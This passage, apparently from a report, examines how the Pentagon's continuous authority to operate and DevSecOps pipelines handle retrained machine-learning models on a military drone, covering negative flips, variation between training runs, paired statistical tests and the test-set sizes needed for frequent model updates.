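About two years later, DoD CIO's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* explained how to apply. The applicant, a software factory or its platform, must already hold an ordinary ATO with no findings rated "high" or "very high". Assessors examine the platform, the processes and the people, and the factory must demonstrate its control gates and provide training records. It also needs a penetration test, in which qualified outsiders try to break in, within 90 days and every year after that. Because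 the assessors also look at people's skills, a change of staff or contractor should matter to them.

The authorizing official and the service's chief information security officer present the case to the department's chief information security officer, who decides. The Army seems to do this differently. In a December 2024 policy, the U.S. Army (2024) describes a cATO as an authorization from its own chief information officer, so the decision may have moved closer to the people who want fast releases.

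A cATO has no expiry date and lasts as long as the factory maintains the required security. The ordinary ATO remains in force during that time. The department can revoke the cATO if monitoring or an outside assessment finds poor security, if careless practice leads to an incident, or if officials become less willing to accept risk. The security staff who watch the system can start a review when a problem exceeds agreed limits, and the department's chief information security officer then decides. A factory that loses its cATO can return to its ordinary ATO if the previous authorizing official agrees. Neither document requires the department to publish a list of approved factories, so it is hard to tell how many systems hold a cATO.

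Permission to release software also does not oblige anyone to accept it. The criteria cite the Navy's Forge factory, whose software runs on ships that each have their own ATO. The factory and the ships need an agreement that allows software to go to the fleet and results to return to the factory. An army unit with drones would be in the same position as the ships. Without such an agreement, version 2 could pass every check and still remain in the factory's repository.

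### Faster buying and faster approval

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered programmes to make the Software Acquisition Pathway their normal route for software. After a planning phase, a programme on this pathway enters an execution phase, in which it builds a minimum viable product, then a first release fit for operations, and keeps adding to that release. Users update their requirements as the work goes on, which avoids the problem with AOC 10.2, whose developers were still working in 2016 to requirements from 2006. However, Lugo and Davis found that the pathway offers little guidance on when to retrain a model.

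By April 2025 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who heads the Air Force's most important information-technology programmes, was already contracting directly with start-ups under the authorities that Hegseth had promoted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *software development*. That month the magazine also described plans for a fast track to security approval, now called Software Fast Track. Companies that could show secure coding and a secure supply chain would quickly get permission to run their products on Pentagon networks, where approval often takes months or years.

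In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a broader Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies heavily on automation and continuous monitoring. In July 2026 the DoW CIO, formerly the DoD CIO, still listed the 2022 memorandum among its current policies.

These reforms would shorten the wait for the drone's contract and security decision. But a company with excellent security can still supply a model that confuses tanks with tractors, and the fast track's evidence about coding and suppliers would not reveal that error.

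### What a cATO covers

Suppose the factory retrains the drone's model on winter images, and version 2 misses half the tanks in front of farm buildings. The developers used an approved pipeline, the scans found nothing, the signature is valid and nobody has broken in. Version 2 is as good as version 1 on every measure that a cATO depends on, so the factory may release it. None of the listed grounds for revocation would clearly apply afterwards either, because poor recognition in ordinary use is not a cybersecurity failure.

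The memorandum seems to go further when it calls for a secure, controlled environment that gives users confidence that software "will perform as designed". A programmer can say exactly what that means for the box on the screen, but nobody designed the model's response to each picture, and the developers have only its scores on sets of images. A secure pipeline can show that the drone carries the weights the developers chose, but those weights may be a poor choice. The DoD CIO criteria ask for security assessment plans to verify the scope of testing, but they set no standard for how well software must perform its mission.

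Separating cybersecurity authorization from performance testing is reasonable, because an authorizing official who specialises in cybersecurity has no particular basis for judging what share of the tanks a model will detect in snow. The Pentagon's software manual already forbids programmes to treat a cATO as a substitute for testing. The name is more of a risk, because a brigade commander who hears that the drone's software is "continuously authorized" could easily suppose that someone has tested how well each version detects tanks.

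The two kinds of risk overlap in data poisoning. If a spy with access to the repository labels 300 tanks as trucks, controls on who may change the data could stop him, and an audit log could identify him later. If the enemy parks oddly painted vehicles where the army's cameras will film them, the images arrive by the proper route and security controls don't flag them. Only someone who looks at the images, or at the retrained model's errors, is likely to notice.

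### Pipeline checks applied to model weights

A pipeline handles a new set of model weights as a large file. Checks of origin and integrity work on the weights much as they do on any other file, but checks that depend on understanding the contents mostly do not work.

| Check | On the box patch | On retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commit record | Shows who changed which lines | Shows who supplied the file, but needs a record of the training data and settings to explain it |
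| Automated tests | Compare each output with an exact expected result | Measure a score over many images, so someone must choose a pass mark |
| Code scan | Finds dangerous patterns in the source | Can check the training and loading programs, and the file for hidden code, but cannot find a blind spot for tanks |
| Bill of materials | Lists the components that may have known flaws | Can list the model, but a list of software components leaves out the training images |
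| Signature | Proves that nobody altered the package | Proves the same for the weights |
| Penetration test | Looks for ways into the system | Still looks for ways in, but covers decoys and camouflage only if testers add them |
| Monitoring | Detects crashes, delays and intrusions | Detects the same faults, but rarely a missed tank |
| Rollback | Restores the old program | Restores the old weights, which may suit the new conditions even less |

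Automated tests change the most. If the box test fails, the patch is wrong. For a model, a control gate might instead require finding at least 170 of 200 tanks, or 85%. Version 2 passes with 171, whether its 29 misses are scattered at random or are all the same vehicle. A model that finds 82% of such tanks in the long run would still pass by luck on about 16% of fresh sets of 200 images. A factory can and should build a gate like this into its pipeline. But the cATO criteria do not specify the pass mark or the images, so someone with authority outside the development team needs to set both.

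Monitoring loses even more of its value with a machine learning model. In the failure over Kabul, planners could see that the page would not load, and the team fixed it quickly. When the model misses a tank, the operator sees a picture of a field with no box in it. The program keeps running, the dashboard shows no fault, and an operator who also misses the tank cannot report it. A team that can repair a fault in two hours may take weeks to learn of this one, unless someone regularly goes back through the drone's images and counts what the model missed.

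## How a model's behaviour changes when it is retrained

After a code patch, testers can usually concentrate on the functions that use the changed lines. They can't narrow their tests this way after retraining, because every output depends on the same weights. Adding 500 pictures of tanks in snow to the training data can change how the model classifies a truck in July. Ordinary training can also make the model wrong about samples it used to get right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that training is designed to minimise the average error, which does not constrain what the model does with any particular sample.

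### Sources of variation

Repeated training on the same data gives different models partly because training usually starts from random weights, takes the images in random order and alters some of them at random, for example by flipping them left to right. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied these sources of randomness one at a time, training 100 copies of a small image-recognition network for each. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The networks were right on about 90% of the 10,000 test pictures, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point. But two copies gave different answers on 10.5% to 10.7% of the pictures on average, whichever source the researchers varied.

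Hardware arithmetic also made retrained models disagree. A computer rounds each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in one such operation. Over a whole training run, this produced about as much disagreement between models as completely new starting weights.

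The researchers traced the effect to instability in training itself. In one experiment they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training the two scores were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with other weights, the finished networks varied nearly as much as if every source of randomness had been left uncontrolled. Developers who control the starting weights and the image order, but not the arithmetic, should therefore expect almost as much churn as if they controlled none of these.

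Developers also change a model's behaviour deliberately when they add new classes. For example, the army may want the model to distinguish tanks with cages from tanks without them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) identifies adding classes as the kind of update most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. An extra class reduces the margins between the existing classes, so a small shift in a boundary can reverse even an answer that the old model gave with confidence.

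The effect of new data is harder to isolate, because any change to the images also changes the course of training. If version 2 scores half a point less than version 1 after the developers add winter images, the cause may be the images or an unlucky training run. The developers can check by training on the old data several times and measuring how much the score varies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such a check on a language model. With the same data and settings, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote as the error bar.

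Finally, developers compress the model for the drone's small computer, often by quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantized a model that answers questions about pictures, storing its weights as 4-bit numbers. Quantization changed about 3% of its answers (265 of 9,000) but barely affected its accuracy.

The effects of compression are fairly predictable when it preserves accuracy. In tests of several image models, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that conversions that preserved accuracy mostly changed answers where the model's top choices had been close. Conversions that damaged accuracy also changed confident answers. Which images received different answers depended partly on chance, because a conversion program sets its rounding scales using a sample of images. For one model, drawing a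 new sample repaired 46% of the changed answers.

Even identical weights can give different answers on different software or hardware. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites a test of language models in which up to 3.2% of decisions changed as the number of simultaneous users rose from one to 64. A drone has only one user, but the example supports the Pentagon's requirement to test the converted model as part of the whole system. A record of the fixed configuration should name both the weights and the software that runs them.

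### Churn and negative flips

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces the study of churn between retrained models to a 2016 paper by Milani Fard and colleagues. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the answers of versions 1 and 2 to image x, and let N be the number of images. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Churn is then:

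C = (1/N) × Σ 1[f₁(xᵢ) ≠ f₂(xᵢ)]

The accuracy of two models only loosely limits churn, the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an old model that is 90% accurate and a new one that is 91% accurate. Churn is 1% if the new model corrects some of the old model's errors and makes no new ones, but 19% if the two models make their errors on entirely different inputs.

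Some churn is welcome, because it includes corrected mistakes. The negative flip rate counts only the losses. With y as the right answer, it is:

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f₁(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f₂(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Some researchers instead divide by the number of inputs the old version got right, which gives a slightly higher figure when the old version was accurate and a much higher one when it was not.

Now suppose the drone's model names the type of vehicle in each of 1,000 test images, and both versions score 95%.

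| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Version 1 wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 3%. Churn is at least 6%, and it could reach 8% if version 2 gives a different wrong answer on each of the 20 images that both versions get wrong. The change in accuracy is gains minus losses, divided by 1,000, which is zero, so a report that gave only the accuracy would show no difference between the versions.

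The 30 losses may also all involve one type of vehicle. Suppose 60 of the images show mobile missile launchers. Version 1 identifies 54 of them correctly (90%), and version 2 only 24 (40%). On the other 940 images, version 1 gets 896 right and version 2 gets 926. Version 2 is then far worse for a crew hunting missile launchers, although it is slightly better for everyone else.

Testers can find this loss easily if they have kept version 1's answer to every image. They list the 30 negative flips, sort them by vehicle type and look at the pictures. If they kept only the score of 95%, they would have to run version 1 again. Even a full list would miss losses of robustness, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* treats as a separate kind of regression. Version 2 may still recognise a launcher in an ordinary picture but miss it after an enemy makes small, deliberate changes to its appearance,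 even though version 1 would still have recognised it.

### What the early experiments found

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how such losses affect a model's users. They paid online workers to play a game in which a program recommended whether to classify an object as defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they worked out the answer without the program. At the start the program was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the program got wrong, such as blue squares.

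Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors. Otherwise, they did worse than teams that kept the old program, because workers had to learn the updated program's weaknesses, though their performance later stabilised. We can't tell from a simple game how long a drone crew would need to adjust, but a crew that receives new weights every two weeks would have little time to do so.

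The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining avoids new errors. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. All the new models were better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old models had got right. A model trained on only 200 cases is weak to begin with, so a mature military model would probably lose much less.

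In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues found the problem in much stronger models. Two large networks that differed only in their starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with one of these large ones still introduced new errors on 3% of the images (the negative flip rate).

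D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models with the same score often perform differently in new conditions. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Developers then cannot use the score to choose between these models, even if only some of them would work in winter.

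The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures gave little indication of how well it would do on the altered ones.

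They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger collection. ObjectNet, in the table below, contains photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions.

| Network and test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | Average disagreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 16.0% |
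| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 50.9% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 0.1 points | 6.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 0.5 points | 25.3% |

The larger network was more accurate and more consistent, but its copies still disagreed about four times as often on the unfamiliar pictures. The researchers found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that looks for eye disease. Performance varied more between copies on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data, although only 287 test images came from that type. Fitting a drone with a new camera could cause similar variation.

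Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, provides the best evidence on the other side. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four lengths of training. After the longest training, the highest and lowest scores differed by 1.4 points. To check whether some networks were truly better, he split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

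The networks were about equally good overall but made different mistakes. Of these networks, 36% classified one picture correctly and 61% classified another correctly, and success on one was almost unrelated to success on the other. Jordan also cites earlier work which found that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as either is wrong. For a drone model with a 5% error rate, that would mean about 50 disagreements in 1,000 images, and up to 25 negative flips, even without any added winter pictures. The ImageNet networks in the table disagreed less than this rule predicts, but 30 negative flips is still realistic for the worked example.

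Jordan found two exceptions to this stability. The first was BERT-Large, a language model whose further training on a small task was unstable, with a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 2 points between runs. The second was in tests on sketches of the ImageNet objects, where the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times that on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

Accuracy on small groups within the data can also vary, even when the overall score is stable. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the variation between groups to those with few training examples. They found that the order of the data mattered more than other sources of randomness, whereas Summers and Dinneen had found no such difference between sources in overall results. Changing the order in a single pass through the data shifted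 accuracy between groups, with a negligible effect on overall performance. They studied groups of people, but a rare vehicle also has few training examples, so the 30 losses might plausibly fall on missile launchers.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors give stable average scores when developers repeat the training. *NIF* (2026) reports four training runs for each of two detectors on DOTA, a collection of aerial images, which makes this the closest of these tests to the drone. Average precision, a common score that combines missed objects and false alarms, had a standard deviation of at most 0.105 points. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, *Order Matters* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points across three runs for each of four detectors. These results agree with Jordan's, but the scores are averages over many kinds of object, so performance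 on one kind could still change a lot.

Models that choose actions, such as those that steer drones, seem to vary more when retrained. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compared two robot-control models, training each from scratch with five random seeds. One succeeded in 77.2% to 80.0% of tasks and the other in 75.5% to 79.0%. The same model did better with every seed, but a single run could have misstated either model's success rate by a percentage point or two.

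Reinforcement learning may be even less repeatable, although the clearest example is older. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes repeated training of MiniGo, a program that learns to play the board game Go. The amount of training MiniGo needed to reach a set standard varied considerably, even with the same seed.

Many developers never measure how much a model's results vary between training runs. According to *AdaSpot* (2026), the reported results for most published methods of finding the exact moment of an event in a video come from a single training run, because training is so expensive. A software factory that retrains every two weeks will face similar pressure to train once and release the result.

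Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, directly measured what users lose when a language model is updated. They compared six pairs of successive models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points. On one set of programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the older model's correct solutions. These updates were much bigger changes than a fortnightly retraining, and often involved a new design and new data.

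*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) in language-model updates that brought smaller gains. This is plausible because an update that raises accuracy by 20 points must correct many errors, whereas one that raises it by half a point may consist mostly of corrections and new errors that cancel out. Routine retraining will often be of the second kind.

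Sheng and Lu also tested whether the old model's uncertainty could predict the losses, which would let testers concentrate on inputs where it was unsure. They measured how often the old model was less certain of a randomly chosen loss than of a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, where guessing would give 50%. For the five updates between closely related models, the figure was 74% to 84% on a large multiple-choice test, but only 44% to 64% on the programming problems. No other signal predicted losses reliably across tasks and updates. Testers can therefore use the old model's uncertainty to choose some of the images they check, but they can't safely ignore the rest.

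### Whether a validated pipeline validates its models

An official who faces 26 versions a year would like to approve the training pipeline once and accept every model it produces, on the grounds that the same checked process and properly checked data should give equally good models. D'Amour and colleagues observed that people often treat models from one pipeline as equivalent if their ordinary test scores match.

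Continuous delivery of retrained models works only if three conditions hold. Repeated training runs must produce models that differ little. The data must stay similar enough for past test results to apply to the next version. The tests must also cover the rare cases that matter, since otherwise a model could fail in those cases and still pass the tests.

Jordan's experiments and the recent detectors are good evidence that average accuracy on familiar images varies little between runs, at least when training is stable. The premise that runs differ little is much weaker for robot control and for unfamiliar conditions, and it fails for individual answers. An official who approves the pipeline can expect the next model to score about 95% on familiar images, but can't know which images it will get wrong.

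Developers retrain the model because the data have changed, so it is awkward to assume that the data are stable. Both D'Amour and Jordan also found that the spread between runs tends to grow as conditions move away from the training data. Adding winter images should help by bringing the training data closer to winter conditions. But developers may have only a few hundred such images for the first winter version, and the problem will return when the camouflage next changes.

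Of the premises, the army can do most about the tests. Jordan derives that when a well-trained model makes a two-way choice, such as tank or no tank, the variance in its test score between training runs is roughly its error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With a 5% error rate and 1,000 images, the standard deviation is √(0.05/2,000), or 0.5 percentage points. If five of the images show a rare type of tank, a version that misses all five loses the same 0.5 points. Testers can't distinguish this failure from an ordinary fluctuation using the overall score, so they need a separate and larger set of images for each type that matters.

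They can run stress tests of this kind overnight, with snow, smoke, blur and each important vehicle type scored separately. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for whatever behaviour the application requires. Such tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. If the enemy mounts a missile launcher on a civilian lorry, the tests won't cover it until somebody collects images of it.

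Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that strong results for one model do not show that the vehicle around it behaves correctly. Suppose a drone's autopilot follows a detection only when the model reports at least 80% confidence. In the eye-disease study, two models that differed only by seed reported confidence in almost the same way on familiar cameras, but differently on the new one. A retrained drone model could likewise find as many tanks as before but report at least 80% confidence for more false detections, which the autopilot would then follow.

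Approving the pipeline is therefore useful, but it does not replace testing each set of weights. Approval gives officials good reason to expect a certain average score, and a version that scores well below it probably has a fault in its data or training. Developers could give officials stronger evidence by training several copies on the same winter data and reporting the spread of scores for each vehicle type. If ten copies all find between 88% and 91% of missile launchers, officials have some reason to trust an eleventh. A range of 40% to 90% would show that the pipeline does not control this ability. This would take ten training runs, which may be practical for a small drone model but not for a large one.

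### Remedies and what they cost

Fixing the seed is the simplest remedy, but according to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), it reproduces a result only if everything else in the computing environment is the same. Summers and Dinneen found that forcing one widely used graphics library to work in a repeatable order slowed its operations by roughly 15%. That is a modest slowdown if it lets developers rebuild version 2 exactly after an accident. But repeatable training won't make version 3 resemble version 2, because even a slight change in the data will change the course of training.

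An ensemble trains several models and averages their outputs, so that mistakes made by only one of them matter less. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues compared these methods by training networks of the same design on the same ImageNet data. They also tried giving more weight in training to images the old model had classified correctly.

| Method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate | Number of weights |
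|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| More weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles for both old and new models | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

The ensemble was the most accurate and had the fewest negative flips, but it was about 16 times as large. A small drone is unlikely to have the computing power or battery to run it, and the researchers considered it impractical for large-scale use.

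Focal distillation, their own method, is a more practical choice. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each image:

[α + β × 1(old model right)] × distance between the new and old outputs

The α term pulls the new model towards the old one on every image, and the β term adds to that pull where the old one was right. The method removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips on ImageNet and raised the error rate by 0.18 points. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it removed a similar share but raised the error rate by 0.72 points. A similar reduction for the drone would leave about 11 of the 30 losses. That may be optimistic, since these experiments used the same data for both models. The remaining 11 could also still all be missile launchers.

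The results for extra weighting are less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues proposed essentially this penalty, which counts the new model's errors more heavily where the old model was right. With simple models, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but the last gains reduced it more. In Yan's deep image networks, the same idea barely reduced negative flips on ImageNet and increased them from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist. Developers should measure whether a penalty works on their own model before they rely on it.

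Some newer methods avoid running a full ensemble. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes earlier work on weight interpolation, which sets a model's weights between their old and new values, so only one model has to run. *MUSCLE* adds a small trained component to a language model, which reduced negative flips and kept most of the gains from the update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) cites a method that sets an upper limit on the negative flip rate and approximates that limit during training. Such a limit would give the drone's developers a clear target, but meeting it on the training images would not guarantee meeting it in the field.

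The drone could also carry both versions of the model. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combined the outputs of the old and new models and found less churn than with competing methods, using less computation than a large ensemble. Running two models still needs more memory and power than running one. Choosing between their answers is also difficult. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old language model, which recovered some correct answers the new model had lost but also lost some the new model had got right. Of the three cases they highlighted, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

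All of these methods except fixed seeds and ensembles keep the new model close to the old one, which can limit what it learns from retraining. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* warns that protecting the old classes may leave the model poorly trained on the new ones. If the developers retrained the drone's model to recognise tanks with cages, a low negative flip rate could mean that the model had learned little about cages. Testers would also need to see its recall on caged tanks.

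## How much testing each new version needs

Testers can report a retrained model's recall on caged tanks only if they have tried it on enough of them. The number needed depends on the claim they want to make, and some claims require far more trials than anyone could run between releases.

### Flights without a failure

Suppose the army wants to show that the drone rarely commits a serious fault, such as steering at its own side's vehicles, and testers will reject any version that does so even once. If each flight succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers want a drone that is no better than R to have little chance of passing. For confidence C in the result, they set that chance to 1 − C, so Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of flights:

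n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, n is −2.303 / −0.105, or 21.9, which testers round up to 22. The table also shows the time and cost of testing, using invented figures for the range's capacity (ten flights a day) and the price of each flight ($5,000).

| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Flights, all successful | Days on the range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 3 | $110,000 |
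| 99% | 230 | 23 | $1.15 million |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 231 | $11.5 million |

If the factory releases a version every week, the 22 flights would fit between releases. To show 99% reliability for every version, testers would need about five ranges working at once and nearly $60 million a year. Showing 99.9% reliability for a single version would occupy a range for most of a year.

Even the 22-flight test would reject most versions that were good enough, because a drone with a true reliability of 95% has only a 32% chance of completing every flight. Testers could instead fly 38 times and allow one failure, which raises that drone's chance of passing to 43%. The test makes sense for rare, serious faults but not for finding tanks. Version 1 found its target in 84% of its trials, and a drone with that success rate has about a 2% chance of 22 successes in a row.

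The formula also assumes that the flights are independent and equally likely to succeed. Ten flights over one field on one afternoon have the same light and parked vehicles, so they may provide much less evidence than ten flights in different places. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) points out that assessors cannot be certain such assumptions hold and gives a way to include their doubt in the calculation.

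### Comparing two versions on the same pictures

For recognition, testers mostly want to know whether version 2 is worse than version 1. They can find out with far fewer pictures if they run both versions on the same ones. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores every picture that both versions got right or both got wrong. If version 2 loses b pictures that version 1 had right (the negative flips) and gains c that version 1 had wrong, the test statistic is:

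(b − c)² / (b + c)

When the two versions are equally accurate, a loss is as likely as a gain, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose that on 1,000 pictures version 2 loses 40 and gains 20, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. The statistic is 400/60, or about 6.7, so testers would conclude that version 2 is worse. If they had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 pictures and got the same two scores, the difference would not quite have been significant at the 5% level.

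In the earlier example, version 2 lost 30 pictures and gained 30. McNemar's test compares only these totals, so the statistic is zero, the best possible result, even though all 30 losses were missile launchers. Testers can avoid this by running the test separately for each type of vehicle. On the launchers alone, version 2 had 30 losses and no gains, which gives a statistic of 30.

Testing each type of target separately leaves fewer pictures in each test, and small tests can miss real losses. Suppose version 2 misses six of the 60 launchers that version 1 found, and finds one that version 1 missed. Its recall on launchers has fallen by about eight percentage points, but it still passes, because two equally good versions that disagreed on seven launchers would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time.

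Testers can instead require evidence that any loss of accuracy in the new version is smaller than a set margin. Statisticians call this non-inferiority testing, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it as one way to argue from test results that a system is safe. This test needs more pictures. If the versions are equally accurate, and on 6% of pictures one is right and the other is wrong, testers need about 3,700 pictures for an 80% chance of showing that version 2 has lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy.

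### Fifty-two updates a year

A test at the 5% level rejects one harmless update in 20. If developers release 52 harmless updates in a year and testers try each on fresh pictures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the average number is 2.6. Each false alarm delays a good model, and after investigating two of them, a team may not take the third alarm seriously.

Testers can hold the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5% by testing each update at a level of 0.05/52, or roughly 0.1%, but they then miss more real losses. With 60 changed answers, version 2 would have to lose 26 more pictures than it gained before they rejected it, compared with 16 at the usual level. They could also keep the 5% level and repeat any failed test on fresh pictures. That reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 12%, but a version that really is worse must fail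 twice before anyone stops it.

Small losses also build up unnoticed. If every weekly version were 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, a comparison on 1,000 pictures would rarely detect the loss, yet the model would lose about ten points in a year. Testers should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that crews flew in an operational test.

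### A worked method for reused test sets

The tests described so far each use fresh pictures, which the army may not have. It could reuse a withheld set, but the set becomes less reliable with repeated use. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how many pictures the set needs to allow for this reuse. Continuous integration is the practice of merging and automatically testing every change, and ease.ml/ci is their system for doing so with models.

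The system separates two teams. An integration team supplies the test set and writes the conditions a new model must meet, for example that it is at least two points more accurate than the old one, or that it changes no more than 10% of the old one's answers. A development team submits models, and the system passes or fails each one. The integration team also chooses an error tolerance, ε, and an acceptable chance of a wrong measurement, δ. To measure one model's accuracy, the basic formula is:

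N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of one percentage point and a 0.01% chance of error, the test needs about 46,000 labelled pictures. If the same set must test 32 models and the developers never learn the results, the system divides the allowed chance of error by 32, which raises the number of pictures to 63,000.

If developers see whether each model passed, they can choose the next model accordingly. After 32 submissions there are 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures, each of which could have led the developers to a different model. The system divides δ by that number, which raises N to 157,000. That is still far fewer than the roughly two million pictures needed to test every model on a new set. This method works because the developers learn only one bit per submission. They could adapt much faster if they saw the exact score.

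Renggli and colleagues then reduced these numbers for the common case where a new model differs little from the old one. The system first uses unlabelled pictures to check that no more than 10% of the answers have changed. When few answers change, accuracy cannot change much either, so measuring the difference takes fewer pictures.

| What testers measure, to within one point | 32 models, results withheld | 32 models, developers see pass or fail |
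|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new model | 63,000 | 157,000 |
| Difference from the old model, basic method | 267,000 | 642,000 |
| Difference from the old model, if at most 10% of answers change | 29,000 | 67,000 |

People also need to label only the pictures on which the two models disagree, because the others cannot affect the difference. That leaves 2,188 labels for a single comparison, or about three hours' work at five seconds a label. With the allowance for 32 models, each new model would need labels for a tenth of the pictures in the bottom row, which is 2,900 or 6,700.

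The researchers tried the method on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to classify the emotions in text messages. The basic formula required 44,268 labelled messages to measure improvements to within two points, but the improved method could work with the 5,509 available from the competition. It left the seventh model in place and rejected the eighth. This matched how the models' accuracy had changed on the test data.

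Several remedies for wear follow from this work. Testers can withhold all results from developers, and ease.ml/ci can send them to an address that developers cannot read. This would be difficult for the drone, because developers can see which versions the army fields. Testers can also limit the number of submissions, and the system raises an alarm when a set reaches its limit. Finally, they can replace the set as soon as a model passes. Until a model passes, developers have seen only failures, so the set needs no more pictures than if the results were secret. The developers then receive the old set, which would ease the shortage of caged tanks described earlier, because pictures that testers withhold this month could help train next month's model.

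*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, gives cruder advice on the same problem. It warns test teams that their first split of data between training and testing will almost certainly be wrong, and tells them to save some data for later.

The sample sizes in ease.ml/ci would be hard for an army to meet. Renggli and colleagues thought 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models reasonable for many of their users, since two to four engineers could supply them in a day at two seconds per label. An analyst who needs a minute to find the vehicles in an aerial picture would take 36 hours to label 2,188 pictures. Pictures of new enemy equipment may not exist in such numbers. With 200 pictures of caged tanks and a 5% chance of error, the basic formula gives a tolerance of nearly nine points. A more exact calculation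 reduces this to about four if the true recall is near 90%. A looser tolerance requires far fewer pictures (five points would need only 6,279 for 32 models with visible results), but the model could then lose several points unnoticed.

The method also assumes that the pictures keep coming from the same source, and it does not detect drift. If the test set dates from summer, version 2 could pass all its conditions and still fail in snow. The calculation that needs fewer pictures applies only if most answers stay the same, so a model retrained heavily for new camouflage may need the full number of pictures when the army has the fewest.

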